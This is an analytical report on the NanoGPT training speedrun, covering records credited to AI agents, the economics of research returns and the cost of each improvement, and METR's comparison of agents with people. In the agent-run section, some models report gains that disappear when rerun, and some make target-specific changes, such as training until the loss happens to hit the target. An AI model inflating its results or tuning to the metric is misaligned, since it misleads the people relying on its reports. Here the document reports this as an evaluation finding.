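Muon's value outside the contest is also a reason to be careful with small-scale gains. Jordan acknowledges that some speedrun methods probably won't work on larger models. When he used the October 2024 recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5-fold gain, compared with a speedup of 3.4 to 3.8 times over the baseline on the small model that month. About 70% of the log gain remained after a twelvefold increase in model size, though the two comparisons use different goals.

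### Records credited to AI agents

Four of the records that METR classified credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four agents were systems that companies had built for this kind of research, not general coding assistants. Brunborg's list gives the times:

| Record | AI system | Main change | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Distributed training and connections between layers | 159.4 | 157.5 |
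| 60 | Locus | Merged steps of the loss calculation | 106.9 | 105.9 |
| 69 | Aster | Memory access | 92.1 | 91.7 |
| 72 | Station | Learning rate and a schedule of text lengths | 91.0 | 89.8 |

Together, the AI-credited records made training 4% faster, which is 1% of the log gain since the start of the contest. A fairer comparison covers only records 32 to 77, where AI-credited records made up 9% of the records and supplied about 6% of the log gain. The median AI-credited record cut training time by about 1%, as did the median record by people alone.

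METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. It warns against concluding that agents have fewer deep ideas than people, because a random sample of four recent human records would look much the same. One AI contribution was impressive in a different way, because Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had overlooked for months.

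The records don't show how much the human partners steered the agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used. Controlled runs can provide some of this information. In its own runs on a related track, Prime Intellect found that agents combined known methods well but needed new human records to keep improving.

Agents have kept trying to set records since METR's count. Wang (2026) reported in June that a system from Recursive had reached 77.34 seconds, down from a record of 79.7. Brunborg's list goes from 79.68 seconds to 79.2 and then 76.26, with no entry at 77.34. Either the contest did not accept the run, or its ideas entered the list in another form.

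### Measuring the gain since 2019

The speedrun began with a program that was already much better than the original GPT-2. BlinkDL's copy of the contest page describes Karpathy's 45-minute run as a hardware-optimised replication with better training data. Measuring from 2019 would therefore give a larger total gain, which METR reports as 707× in Parker Whitfill's estimate and about 75× in Hans Gundlach's.

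The figures measure different things. Whitfill's is the fall in training time on fixed hardware, so it excludes gains from faster chips. It includes gains from needing fewer operations and from running more operations per second on the same chip, which engineers can do by storing numbers less precisely or moving data around the chip more efficiently. Both researchers estimate that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years that compounds to a factor of 27 to 41, which leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for better use of the chip. On a log scale, the two sources contribute about equally.

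Gundlach's figure measures a fall in cost, so it also depends on the price of computing. Dividing the $43,000 cost of OpenAI's 2019 run by the $576 cost of Karpathy's 2024 version also gives 75. If this is the comparison behind Gundlach's estimate, it ends at about the point where the speedrun started, so it leaves out the contest's gains. But Karpathy's later $73 run uses many improvements from the speedrun, according to a post of his that Willison (2026) quotes.

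If Whitfill's estimate includes the contest's 31×, the remaining 23× came before the contest started, so it was all prior work for the speedrun's entrants. Adding it to METR's imported ideas raises their share to 76% and cuts invention's from 14% to 7%. But someone in the field had to invent much of what went into the 23×. The speedrun's records can't be used to divide that gain, because they begin after it.

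### The record that changed the shares

The contest's biggest gains came after METR's classification. Between March and autumn 2026, many small records brought the time down from 85.8 seconds to 67.6. Then a single entry cut it to 39.9. According to Brunborg's list, that entry combined a new optimizer, fewer layers, less precise arithmetic, a table of token sequences with 84.6 million rows, and other changes. It would be hard to give this mix a single provenance label. The entry's 1.69× gain is larger than the gain from everything METR counted as invented.

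On October 28, Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds. The machine's ordinary processors (CPUs) had been mostly idle while the graphics processors trained the model. Brunborg used the CPUs to build a table of the tokens that follow each *n-gram* (a sequence of n tokens) in a 37-billion-token collection of text. The method relies on many sequences recurring across web text. As the model processes a passage, it receives the most common continuations as hints, and it learns during training how much weight to give them.

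The hints help most when the test text repeats something rare. For example, the test set contains passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, and so probably never in the text the model trains on. Without hints, a model's loss on such passages is 3.4 to 4.6, so it gives the correct token a probability of 1–3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19 and the probability is 83–97%. Brunborg notes that most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertising copy.

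This one record made training almost six times faster. All the earlier records since January 2025 had made it 5.4 times faster.

There are reasonable arguments for three different labels:

- **Invented.** No earlier record had used idle CPUs to look up hints, so the idea arguably originated in the speedrun, which is METR's test.
- **Adapted.** Researchers were counting n-grams long before neural language models existed, and Brunborg calls the hints "retrieval-augmented", a term for older methods that let a model consult stored text. Speedrun entrants had also been using tables of token sequences since record 62.
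- **Added compute and data.** The CPUs now do work that nobody had asked of them before, and the collection is about 50 times as large as the text that the three-minute program trained on in 2025.

The choice of label changes the division of the whole contest. The gain from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds is about 400×, and the hints account for 30% of its logarithm. The table below keeps METR's labels for the first 77 records and leaves the other records since March unlabelled:

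| Label for the hints | Imported | Adapted | Invented | Compute and data | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (METR's count to March) | 55% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Invented | 32% | 18% | 37% | – | 13% |
| Adapted | 32% | 48% | 8% | – | 13% |
| Added compute and data | 32% | 18% | 8% | 30% | 13% |

Invention is either the largest source of progress or the smallest, depending on what one calls a single record.

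"Adapted" seems the best of the three labels, since the method makes significant changes to a well-known idea. But the method and the extra text depended on each other. The lookup method would be useless without text to look things up in, and the model couldn't have trained on 37 billion tokens in seven seconds without the method. If neither would have helped alone, the Shapley value splits the log gain equally between them. Invention's share of the total is then 23%, not 37%, even if the method counts as an invention.

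An experiment could divide the credit between Brunborg's method and the extra text better than the Shapley value does. His program could build its table only from the tokens that the model trains on. The share of the gain that remained would show how much credit the method deserves. The examples from *Moby-Dick* suggest that the size of the collection matters, but a much smaller collection would probably contain most of the ordinary phrases.

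It's also debatable whether the rules allow the hints. The February 2025 rules forbid changes to the underlying token streams, and Jordan left a faster run from January 2025 off the official list because it had split the text into tokens differently. Brunborg's method doesn't change the token streams, but it gives the model extra information about them. But Jordan defines the goal as any valid probability model that assigns a high enough probability to the test text, and a model with hints can meet that definition. The description of the run as a world record comes from Brunborg, not from a decision by the organisers.

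Whatever its status, the record shows how much results depend on the contest's fixed goal. When the measure is time on a given machine, a method that uses otherwise idle CPUs looks like a pure efficiency gain, although a count of operations would include the CPUs' work. A lower loss on web text also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has improved at anything else, especially when some of the improvement comes from recognising quotations.

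### Failed attempts and discarded ideas

The speedrun's records contain only successes, so nobody knows how many inventions failed for each one that worked. The MATLAB study could compare the success rates of tweaks and leaps because MathWorks kept the 94% of entries that failed to take the lead, though those data still omit what contestants tried privately. If inventions fail more often than imports, as leaps failed more often than tweaks, the speedrun's records understate the effort that invention takes. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one frequent entrant advises having 20 bad ideas first to get a good one. The records also omit the labour behind each improvement, though METR (2026) has estimated that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of labour.

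The gain credited to an idea also depends on what was already in the program when the idea was added, so a change and its later reversal can both count as gains. The part of a language model that reads tokens and the part that predicts them can share a table of parameters or have one each. In November 2024, giving each part its own table helped cut the record from 12.0 to 10.8 minutes. Much later, when the program had changed a great deal, an entry that made the two parts share a table again cut the time by another 2.5%. Two records after that, a set of changes that included separating the tables two-thirds of the way through training saved 2.4%.

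Some ideas credited in the record history are no longer in the program. Record 73 added a scheme for passing information between layers and saved 0.7%. Four records later, another entrant saved 0.8% by replacing that scheme with something simpler. The record history still counts the discarded scheme's 0.7% toward the total, although the scheme would get no credit in an ablation of the finished program.

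Muon's credit varies in the same way. The record that introduced it accounts for 7% of the log gain to March 2026. Two later records improved Muon and spread its work across the eight processors, and neither would have helped without it. Counting them as part of Muon doubles its share to 14%.

Averaging each change's effect over different orders would treat these cases consistently, and the speedrun is cheap enough to make this worth considering. At the price Karpathy paid for a similar machine, about $24 an hour, 1.43 minutes of training costs around 60 cents, although compiling each new version would cost more. Testing every combination of 77 changes would take more than 10^23 runs, but a researcher could estimate these averages, called Shapley values, from a few hundred randomly chosen orders. The main obstacle is that many combinations wouldn't run, because code written to speed up one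 version of the model often doesn't work with another.

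## Diminishing-returns models and the cost of the next improvement

A list of records shows how large each gain was, but not whether it was large for the effort behind it. A 3% speedup that took an afternoon is more impressive than one that took a month of full-time work. To judge gains relative to effort, we need a model of how much progress a given amount of research usually produces. A gain far above the model's prediction needs an explanation, such as an unusually good idea, borrowed work or computation that nobody counted.

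### The research production function

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

> growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, such as the inverse of the compute needed for a fixed result. I is the research input at a given time, such as the number of people working on the problem. θ sets how productive research is in general.

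The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that we should expect β to be positive because researchers can find each idea only once, and AI researchers have already used up easy ones such as removing duplicated text from training data.

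The exponent λ measures how well simultaneous efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.

To find what a stretch of research buys, multiply both sides by A^β and add up over time:

> A₂^β − A₁^β = β × θ × (total of I^λ over the period)

Once efficiency has grown a lot, A₁^β is small enough to ignore. Now imagine that the field had employed twice as many researchers in every year. The total on the right would be 2^λ times as large, so final efficiency would be 2^(λ/β) times as large. The exponent in that last expression is the *returns to research*:

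> r = λ / β

It gives the number of doublings of efficiency that come from doubling cumulative research input. With r at 2, twice the research gives four times the efficiency. With r at 0.5, it gives 1.4 times. (This assumes that the extra input comes from more people in each year. A field that keeps the same staff for longer gets 1/β doublings, since it avoids the extra duplication.)

When research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input, so those two rates are enough for a quick estimate of r.

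Forecasters pay special attention to whether r exceeds 1. If AI systems did all the research, doubling their efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many of them. With r above 1, that extra labour would more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress would accelerate until something else held it back.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The last column shows the quick estimate from growth rates:

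| Field | r | Uncertainty | Quick estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Only the one for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1.

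Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the test runs that volunteers' computers completed. Its efficiency grew 55% a year while testing grew 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives the quick estimate of r, 2.4. The full fit puts λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r is 0.83, and 23% growth in testing would sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency in the long run. Under the fitted model, much of the observed progress therefore belongs to a fast early phase, whose growth rate the quick method wrongly treats as permanent.

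The other four estimates each rest on a single figure for the average rate of progress, combined with broad initial assumptions about β and λ. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the people who had published on each subject. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has an especially weak basis. Erdil and colleagues took the statement by Fichte and colleagues that software had mattered at least as much as hardware and combined it with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in speed every two years. They concluded that solvers also doubled in speed every two years, but Fichte and colleagues had counted solved problems, not speed.

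Choosing what to count as research input is harder than fitting the curve. Erdil and colleagues note that for computer chess, the input could be the programmers of the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrow count can grow much faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing. They also warn that counting only people leaves out the growth of computing for experiments, so progress that came from computing is credited to people.

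Even a plausible measure of research input may have no detectable effect. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to American productivity and researcher numbers from 1948 to 2014, they couldn't rule out that researchers made no difference (p = 0.13). The two series rise together so closely that 66 years of data are about as informative about β and λ separately as three independent observations. The Stockfish data give stronger evidence of an effect (p = 0.004), but researchers may put more effort into a project when it looks promising, which would distort the estimate.

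Later estimates for AI are similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. Tadepalli gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research input to be tripling each year.

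That last calculation shows how much r depends on the disputed estimates of algorithmic progress. If research input triples each year, Anson Ho's best guess of 10× annual progress implies an r of 2.1. The ends of his 80% interval, 2× and 50×, imply 0.6 and 3.6. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself, more than knowing everything else in his model would.

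### How often records should fall

A second yardstick needs no data on effort. Suppose that every attempt at a record is an independent draw from the same distribution, like throws by an athlete who never improves. The latest of n attempts is equally likely to hold any rank, so it is the best so far with probability 1/n. The expected number of records after n attempts is then

> 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

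This sum grows very slowly. A thousand attempts produce seven or eight records on average, and a million produce about 14. The 77 records that the NanoGPT speedrun had accumulated by March 2026 would take around 10^33 attempts.

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) tested this model on 1,731 world records from 25 categories of video-game speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a game as fast as possible. If players made attempts at a constant rate, each wait for a new record should be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The actual waits were constant or lengthened slowly, and the same was true of records on machine-learning benchmarks. Luck over repeated attempts therefore can't explain either pattern, so players and researchers must be making attempts more often, or making better ones, as time goes on.

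Erdil and Sevilla got further by modelling the size of each improvement:

> size of improvement number t = a × t^b × random factor

The exponent b was about −0.9 for video games, so the typical improvement roughly halves each time the number of records doubles. For machine-learning benchmarks it was about −0.6, so each doubling reduces the typical improvement by about a third. If b is below −1, improvements shrink so fast that records approach a floor above zero, but the benchmarks showed no sign of such a floor.

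The random factor is large. About 95% of improvements should be between a seventh of the predicted size and seven times it, and roughly one in 50 should be larger than that. The model's actual errors matched this. So a record several times larger than the last few is no evidence of anything special.

In the later part of the speedrun, the median record cut training time by about 1%, so an outlier would be a record of more than about 7%. METR reports that no record between January 2025 and April 2026 contributed more than 8%, which is about what the model predicts for some 60 records. The n-gram hint record of October 2026 was far outside this range, with a log gain nearly 180 times that of a 1% record. Erdil and Sevilla saw a few such breaks in their video-game data and left them out of the model. A break shows that something about the process changed, which could equally be a new idea or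 a resource that nobody had used before.

The speedrun also departs from the model, less dramatically, in the average size of its improvements. METR found that this stayed steady between records 19 and 82, whereas the model predicts a fall of three-quarters at the video-game rate, or more than half at the benchmark rate. But the size of each improvement is so random that 64 records are barely enough to distinguish the slower decline from no decline.

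### What 1% costs in the NanoGPT speedrun

To use effort as a yardstick, METR had to find out how long people had worked on the speedrun. It started by interviewing two contributors who had set 25 of the first 82 records between them, and asked for details of six:

| Record | Speedup | Hours reported | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
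| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Most of this time went into ideas that failed. For record 34, one contributor spent about 20 hours looking at the model's behaviour before finding the idea, then three to five hours tuning it. Record 58 came from a list of about 30 ideas that its author tried over a Christmas break.

METR then asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the effort behind every record. METR gave it the code changes, the discussion and the timing logs, and it estimated the effort for research, implementation and experiments separately. Its estimates averaged 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1%.

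This judge was only weakly accurate on individual records. Record 46 took 40 hours, mostly spent on reading and experiments, but led to only a small code change, and the judge estimated about seven hours. Its estimates for the six records totaled about 90 hours, while the contributors reported 142. METR therefore multiplied all the judge's estimates by 142/90, or 1.58, which raises the 10 hours per 1% to about 16. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

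At this rate, halving the training time takes 69 successive cuts of 1%, or about 1,100 hours of work. METR's total for the contest up to April 2026 is 1,650 hours.

The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone puts the time needed for a 1% improvement between 11 and 26 hours. Correcting other errors would mostly raise the estimate. One contributor estimated that he spent another 500 hours over the year thinking about the speedrun and chatting with others about it. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the 24-hour average that METR counted. The estimate also leaves out people who tried and never set a record. METR thinks a large uncounted workforce is less likely because ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speedup.

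METR also compared the work needed for imported and invented changes. An imported change took about two hours of work per 1%, and an invented one took roughly eight times as much. This ratio depends on the judge, whom METR had told that inventions need more exploration than imports. METR's instructions also gave "genuinely novel inventions" as an example of work that takes 35 hours or more, so some of the eightfold difference must come from the instructions.

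The interviews don't show the same pattern. Record 58, which METR classes as an invention, took nine hours per 1% improvement. Record 38, which the judge classed as imported, took 53 because its author spent a couple of days tuning a published method that at first gave no benefit. Six records are too few to draw a conclusion. Imports also dominated the early part of the contest, when the program was easy to improve, so if METR's comparison includes those records, some of the difference is due to timing.

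### Why the cost hardly seems to rise

Training time fell by half between early 2025 and early 2026, yet METR found no rise in the hours needed for each 1% improvement. In the production function with λ = 1, the hours needed for the next 1% are proportional to A^β. If A doubles and the hours stay the same, 2^β must be 1, so β = 0. Taken literally, this means ideas weren't getting harder to find, and r would be infinite. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

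The finding is also compatible with ordinary diminishing returns. With Stockfish's β of 0.48, doubling efficiency would raise the effort needed for the next 1% by 39%. The hours per 1% in the interviews vary 14-fold from one record to another, so an increase that small would be very hard to see. The judge's estimates showed no trend either, although it had been told that later records involve more complicated code that takes longer to understand.

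Research outside the contest could make the measured β much smaller than the true β. The hours contributors need for a 1% improvement are proportional to A^β / θ, and θ rises whenever someone else publishes a useful method. Suppose the true β is 1, so that ideas become twice as hard to find when efficiency doubles. If new papers make contributors twice as productive over the same period, the two effects cancel and the measured β is zero. The contributors' hours would then be a shrinking part of the true research input.

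There is some evidence for this. Three of the six records in the interviews (38, 43 and 46) came from published research. They took contributors 17 hours per 1% improvement, compared with 13 for the other three, so using published ideas wasn't faster. The researchers who published those ideas had also spent time on them, which METR doesn't count. One of the two contributors tried to keep up with the literature and read nearly everything on one topic before setting record 46. The other rarely read papers and looked for unusual ideas that weren't in them.

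Experience can have the same effect as outside research. Both contributors said that setting a record hadn't become quicker with practice. Their tools and intuition improved, but the remaining ideas were harder to find. If these effects were about equal, the hours needed per record would stay flat even as ideas became scarcer.

Over the whole contest, the cost clearly rose. METR estimates that it was around $200 per 1% before about record 19, less than a tenth of the later figure. Comparing the midpoints of the two phases gives a β of very roughly 1.5. That number is no better as a measure of how fast ideas run out, since the early records were cheap mainly because other researchers had already done the work. A single β can't describe both a period of catching up and a period of original work, so the cost of a new gain has to be compared with costs from the same period.

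### Compute as an input to finding ideas

METR's $2,500 figure covers only labour. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, or about $280 per record. Labour came to about $3,600 per record at METR's wage, so computing was around 7% of the cost. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Many well-known methods also began with little computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the computation behind the experiments in the original papers. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, which eight H100 processors, the speedrun's standard machine, could perform in a few hours. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if researchers had been limited to that hardware,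 or to the total number of operations used to train GPT-2.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they compute the same result more efficiently and a short test can check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many processors, took a negligible number of operations to develop, but its inventors used machines that could perform 50,000 trillion operations a second, nearly 600 times as many as the Transformer team's.

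Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the number of operations grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. This doesn't prove that newer ideas need more compute, because researchers with bigger machines may run bigger experiments. Barnett points out that they could probably have managed with less.

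His totals also cover only experiments in the published papers, so they miss failed attempts, earlier research that the papers built on, and later work that tested the methods at scale. Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. The result is good evidence that people can come up with valuable ideas using modest hardware, but weaker evidence that a field could find out which of those ideas work in large models without much more hardware.

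### Whether researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can stand in for compute in research. They split the research input I into research compute K and labour L:

> I = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Set γ to one half, start with one unit of each input, and then multiply labour by 100 while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research input rises 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't even double, however many more researchers join.

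A company that wants the most research for its money will respond to prices in a way that reveals σ. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, it will buy more compute per researcher, and the easier the substitution, the larger the shift:

> ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu fitted this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that more or better researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute.

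They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. The relevant input is then research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. With that ratio in place of K, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

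The two results differ because a unit of compute became far cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every company. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would matter little, but if it changed, both results could be biased. The second result is affected more, because the assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, a quantity the model is supposed to explain. The first result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a different price calculation lowered σ from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings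 inconclusive.

The speedrun contributors' experience fits either version of the model. Every record makes the next experiment cheaper, because contributors keep training the same small model. At a constant rental price, the cost of a full run fell from about $18 at the start of the contest to less than 60 cents by March 2026. When tests are this cheap, people will run out of ideas before they run out of money to test them. For developers of frontier models, by contrast, a full-scale test gets more expensive with each generation.

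Frontier companies also spend their money differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, that staff numbers grow two to three times a year, and that the stock of chips grows about 3.3 times a year. They also show that if a company spends its budget efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in that input. The growth of research effort is then

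> labour's share × growth of labour + compute's share × growth of compute

with growth in logarithms. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds of spending and staff grow 2.5× a year, compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort.

Much of what benchmark studies call algorithmic progress would then depend on the compute used in the experiments that found the algorithms. The 70% is very rough, since some of those chips serve customers and the companies may not spend efficiently. It also applies to a period when both inputs were growing. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a halt in compute growth would slow progress much more than the shares suggest, because researchers would still have ideas but could not increase the number they test at the scale that matters.

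## Comparing AI agents with people at the same budget

People who use AI agents to improve programs tend to report that the gains come quickly at first and then dwindle. So even if an agent with $1,000 to spend improves a program more than a researcher would for the same money, a second $1,000 may not buy another gain of the same size, and there may still be reason to hire the researcher.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this by treating possible improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks faster and more cheaply than a person but reaches only the lower branches. Adding a second robot clears those branches sooner, but it can't reach any higher.

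In their model, a fraction λ of all possible improvements lies within the agent's reach, while people can find any of them. Spending on agents (x_A) and on people (x_H) finds the remaining improvements at rates r_A and r_H. The share still to be found is

> remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the lower branches, where both search, and the second covers the upper ones, where only people do.

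The next dollar should go to whoever will find more with it. The agent's return is r_A times the first term, and the person's is r_H times everything that remains. The agent's return falls faster because its part of the tree empties faster. The two returns are equal when spending on the agent reaches

> switch point = (1 / r_A) × ln[λ (r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

Spending on people cancels out of this formula. If λ × r_A is no larger than r_H, the agent isn't worth starting.

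Take λ = 0.5, an agent rate of 10 and a human rate of 1. The agent starts out finding improvements five times as fast as a person would for the same money. The switch point is ln(9) / 10, or 0.22 units of spending. By then the agent has found eight-ninths of what it can reach. The last ninth is about 6% of all the improvements, and the 50% out of reach is untouched, so 56% remain. This is what the next 0.22 units would buy:

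| Spending | Improvements left |
|---|---|
| 0.22 on the agent | 56% |
| 0.22 on the agent, then 0.22 more on the agent | 51% |
| 0.22 on the agent, then 0.22 on a person | 45% |

The agent's first run found 44% of the improvements and its second only 5%.

### Why the starting point matters

At the switch point, the agent can make only a tenth of the remaining improvements, compared with half at the beginning. An identical agent that started from there would do no better than a person with its first dollar and worse with every dollar after that. Anyone who tested only this second agent would conclude that it was useless, although it is as capable as the first.

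Earlier work by people has a different effect in the model, because people are assumed to find low and high improvements at the same rate. Half of what they leave is therefore still within agents' reach, and 0.22 units of agent spending cuts the remainder by 44%. This probably overstates what agents can do, because people often take the easiest improvements first, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun.

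The starting point can also make a shallow change look impressive. Cunningham and Shetty mention an agent that achieved a 142-fold speedup in the AlgoTune benchmark by replacing plain Python code with calls to a fast numerical library.

The contributions of agents and people overlap because they would find some of the same improvements. Suppose the agent spends 0.22 units, enough to find 44% of the improvements alone, and people spend 0.69 units, enough to find 50%. Together they find 72% rather than the sum, 94%. In this model, taking the logarithm of the share not yet found removes the overlap. The agent cuts that share by 44% and people cut it by half, in either order, so the agent accounts for 46% of the log reduction and people for 54%.

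The model leaves out some things that matter in practice. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their search, and that a human discovery can create new work for agents. A new optimizer, for example, comes with settings that an agent could tune.

### The expenditure horizon

METR used this idea to design a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human researchers make equal progress on the same optimisation problem. The agent does better than the researchers on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

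In the worked example, an agent and a person who start from the same program have made equal progress once each has spent 0.69 units. This horizon is about three times the switch point, which is the point at which to stop using the agent. A person would need 0.59 units to get as far as the agent does with 0.22, so using the agent saves 0.37 units.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with 61 human experts on the same seven research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents tried new solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but most of those solutions were no better than the starting program.

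In July 2026, METR reported runs of six models on the speedrun. Each started from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds, and had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. The agents could test many ideas at once on four machines with eight H100 processors each. None of the models showed knowledge of later records.

An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that only looked faster by chance. METR told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, then reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains reported by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so those models had a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, assuming each 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour.

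The two best models were Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with about 1%. People would be expected to gain about 4% for $10,000.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed human cost. METR recalculated it with two other prices, and dividing each horizon by the price gives the gain at which agent and person draw level:

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Gain there | GPT-5.5 horizon | Gain there |
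|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

The horizons roughly quadruple between the second and third rows, but the gains hardly change because the agents had almost stopped improving by then. At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake the agents almost immediately and the ranking of the two models reverses. The size of the gain that remains after rechecking is therefore a more reliable result than the horizon in dollars.

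### Which changes were worth keeping

METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the two best agents' work. The maintainer would have merged roughly 70% of the ideas, but these produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only the ideas that would have been merged, the gains were around 0.9% and 0.5%, or about one ordinary human record at most.

Opus 4.8's best change saved 0.6–0.8% by cutting the scheduled training steps from 1,450 to 1,390 and giving a larger share of them to the final stage, which uses longer texts. The change that the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch came from GPT-5.5, which found from its own timing logs that loading data was slow and rewrote that part of the program, saving 0.4%.

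The rejected changes were too specific to the target loss of 3.28. Opus 4.8 let training run past the end of its schedule until the loss happened to reach the target. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. The maintainer thought freezing layers late in training was a reasonable technique, but this version was too brittle to merge.

The agents spent most of their search adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few numbers, and the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Even the settings worth merging would be less useful for other models than the changes to architecture and systems that people often contribute.

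When the agents stopped at a 1.5% improvement, much larger improvements were still possible. By autumn, contributors, some perhaps with help from AI, had more than halved the record even before the n-gram hints.

### Gains on programs with less work behind them

Andrej Karpathy got a much bigger gain from an agent in March 2026. In his project *autoresearch*, an agent edited a small language model's training program, trained the model for about five minutes on one H100, and kept the edit if the loss fell. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. The average gain per successful change was therefore roughly half a percent, similar to the better changes in METR's runs, but Karpathy's agent found many more of them.

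The most likely reason is the starting point. Karpathy had tuned the program, nanochat, by hand, but it had not been through 78 rounds of public competition. The agent mostly adjusted constants in the optimizer and added a scaling factor. It also tried changing the random seed. Karpathy said he hadn't found the adjustments himself and that they combined well, but he didn't consider them "ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

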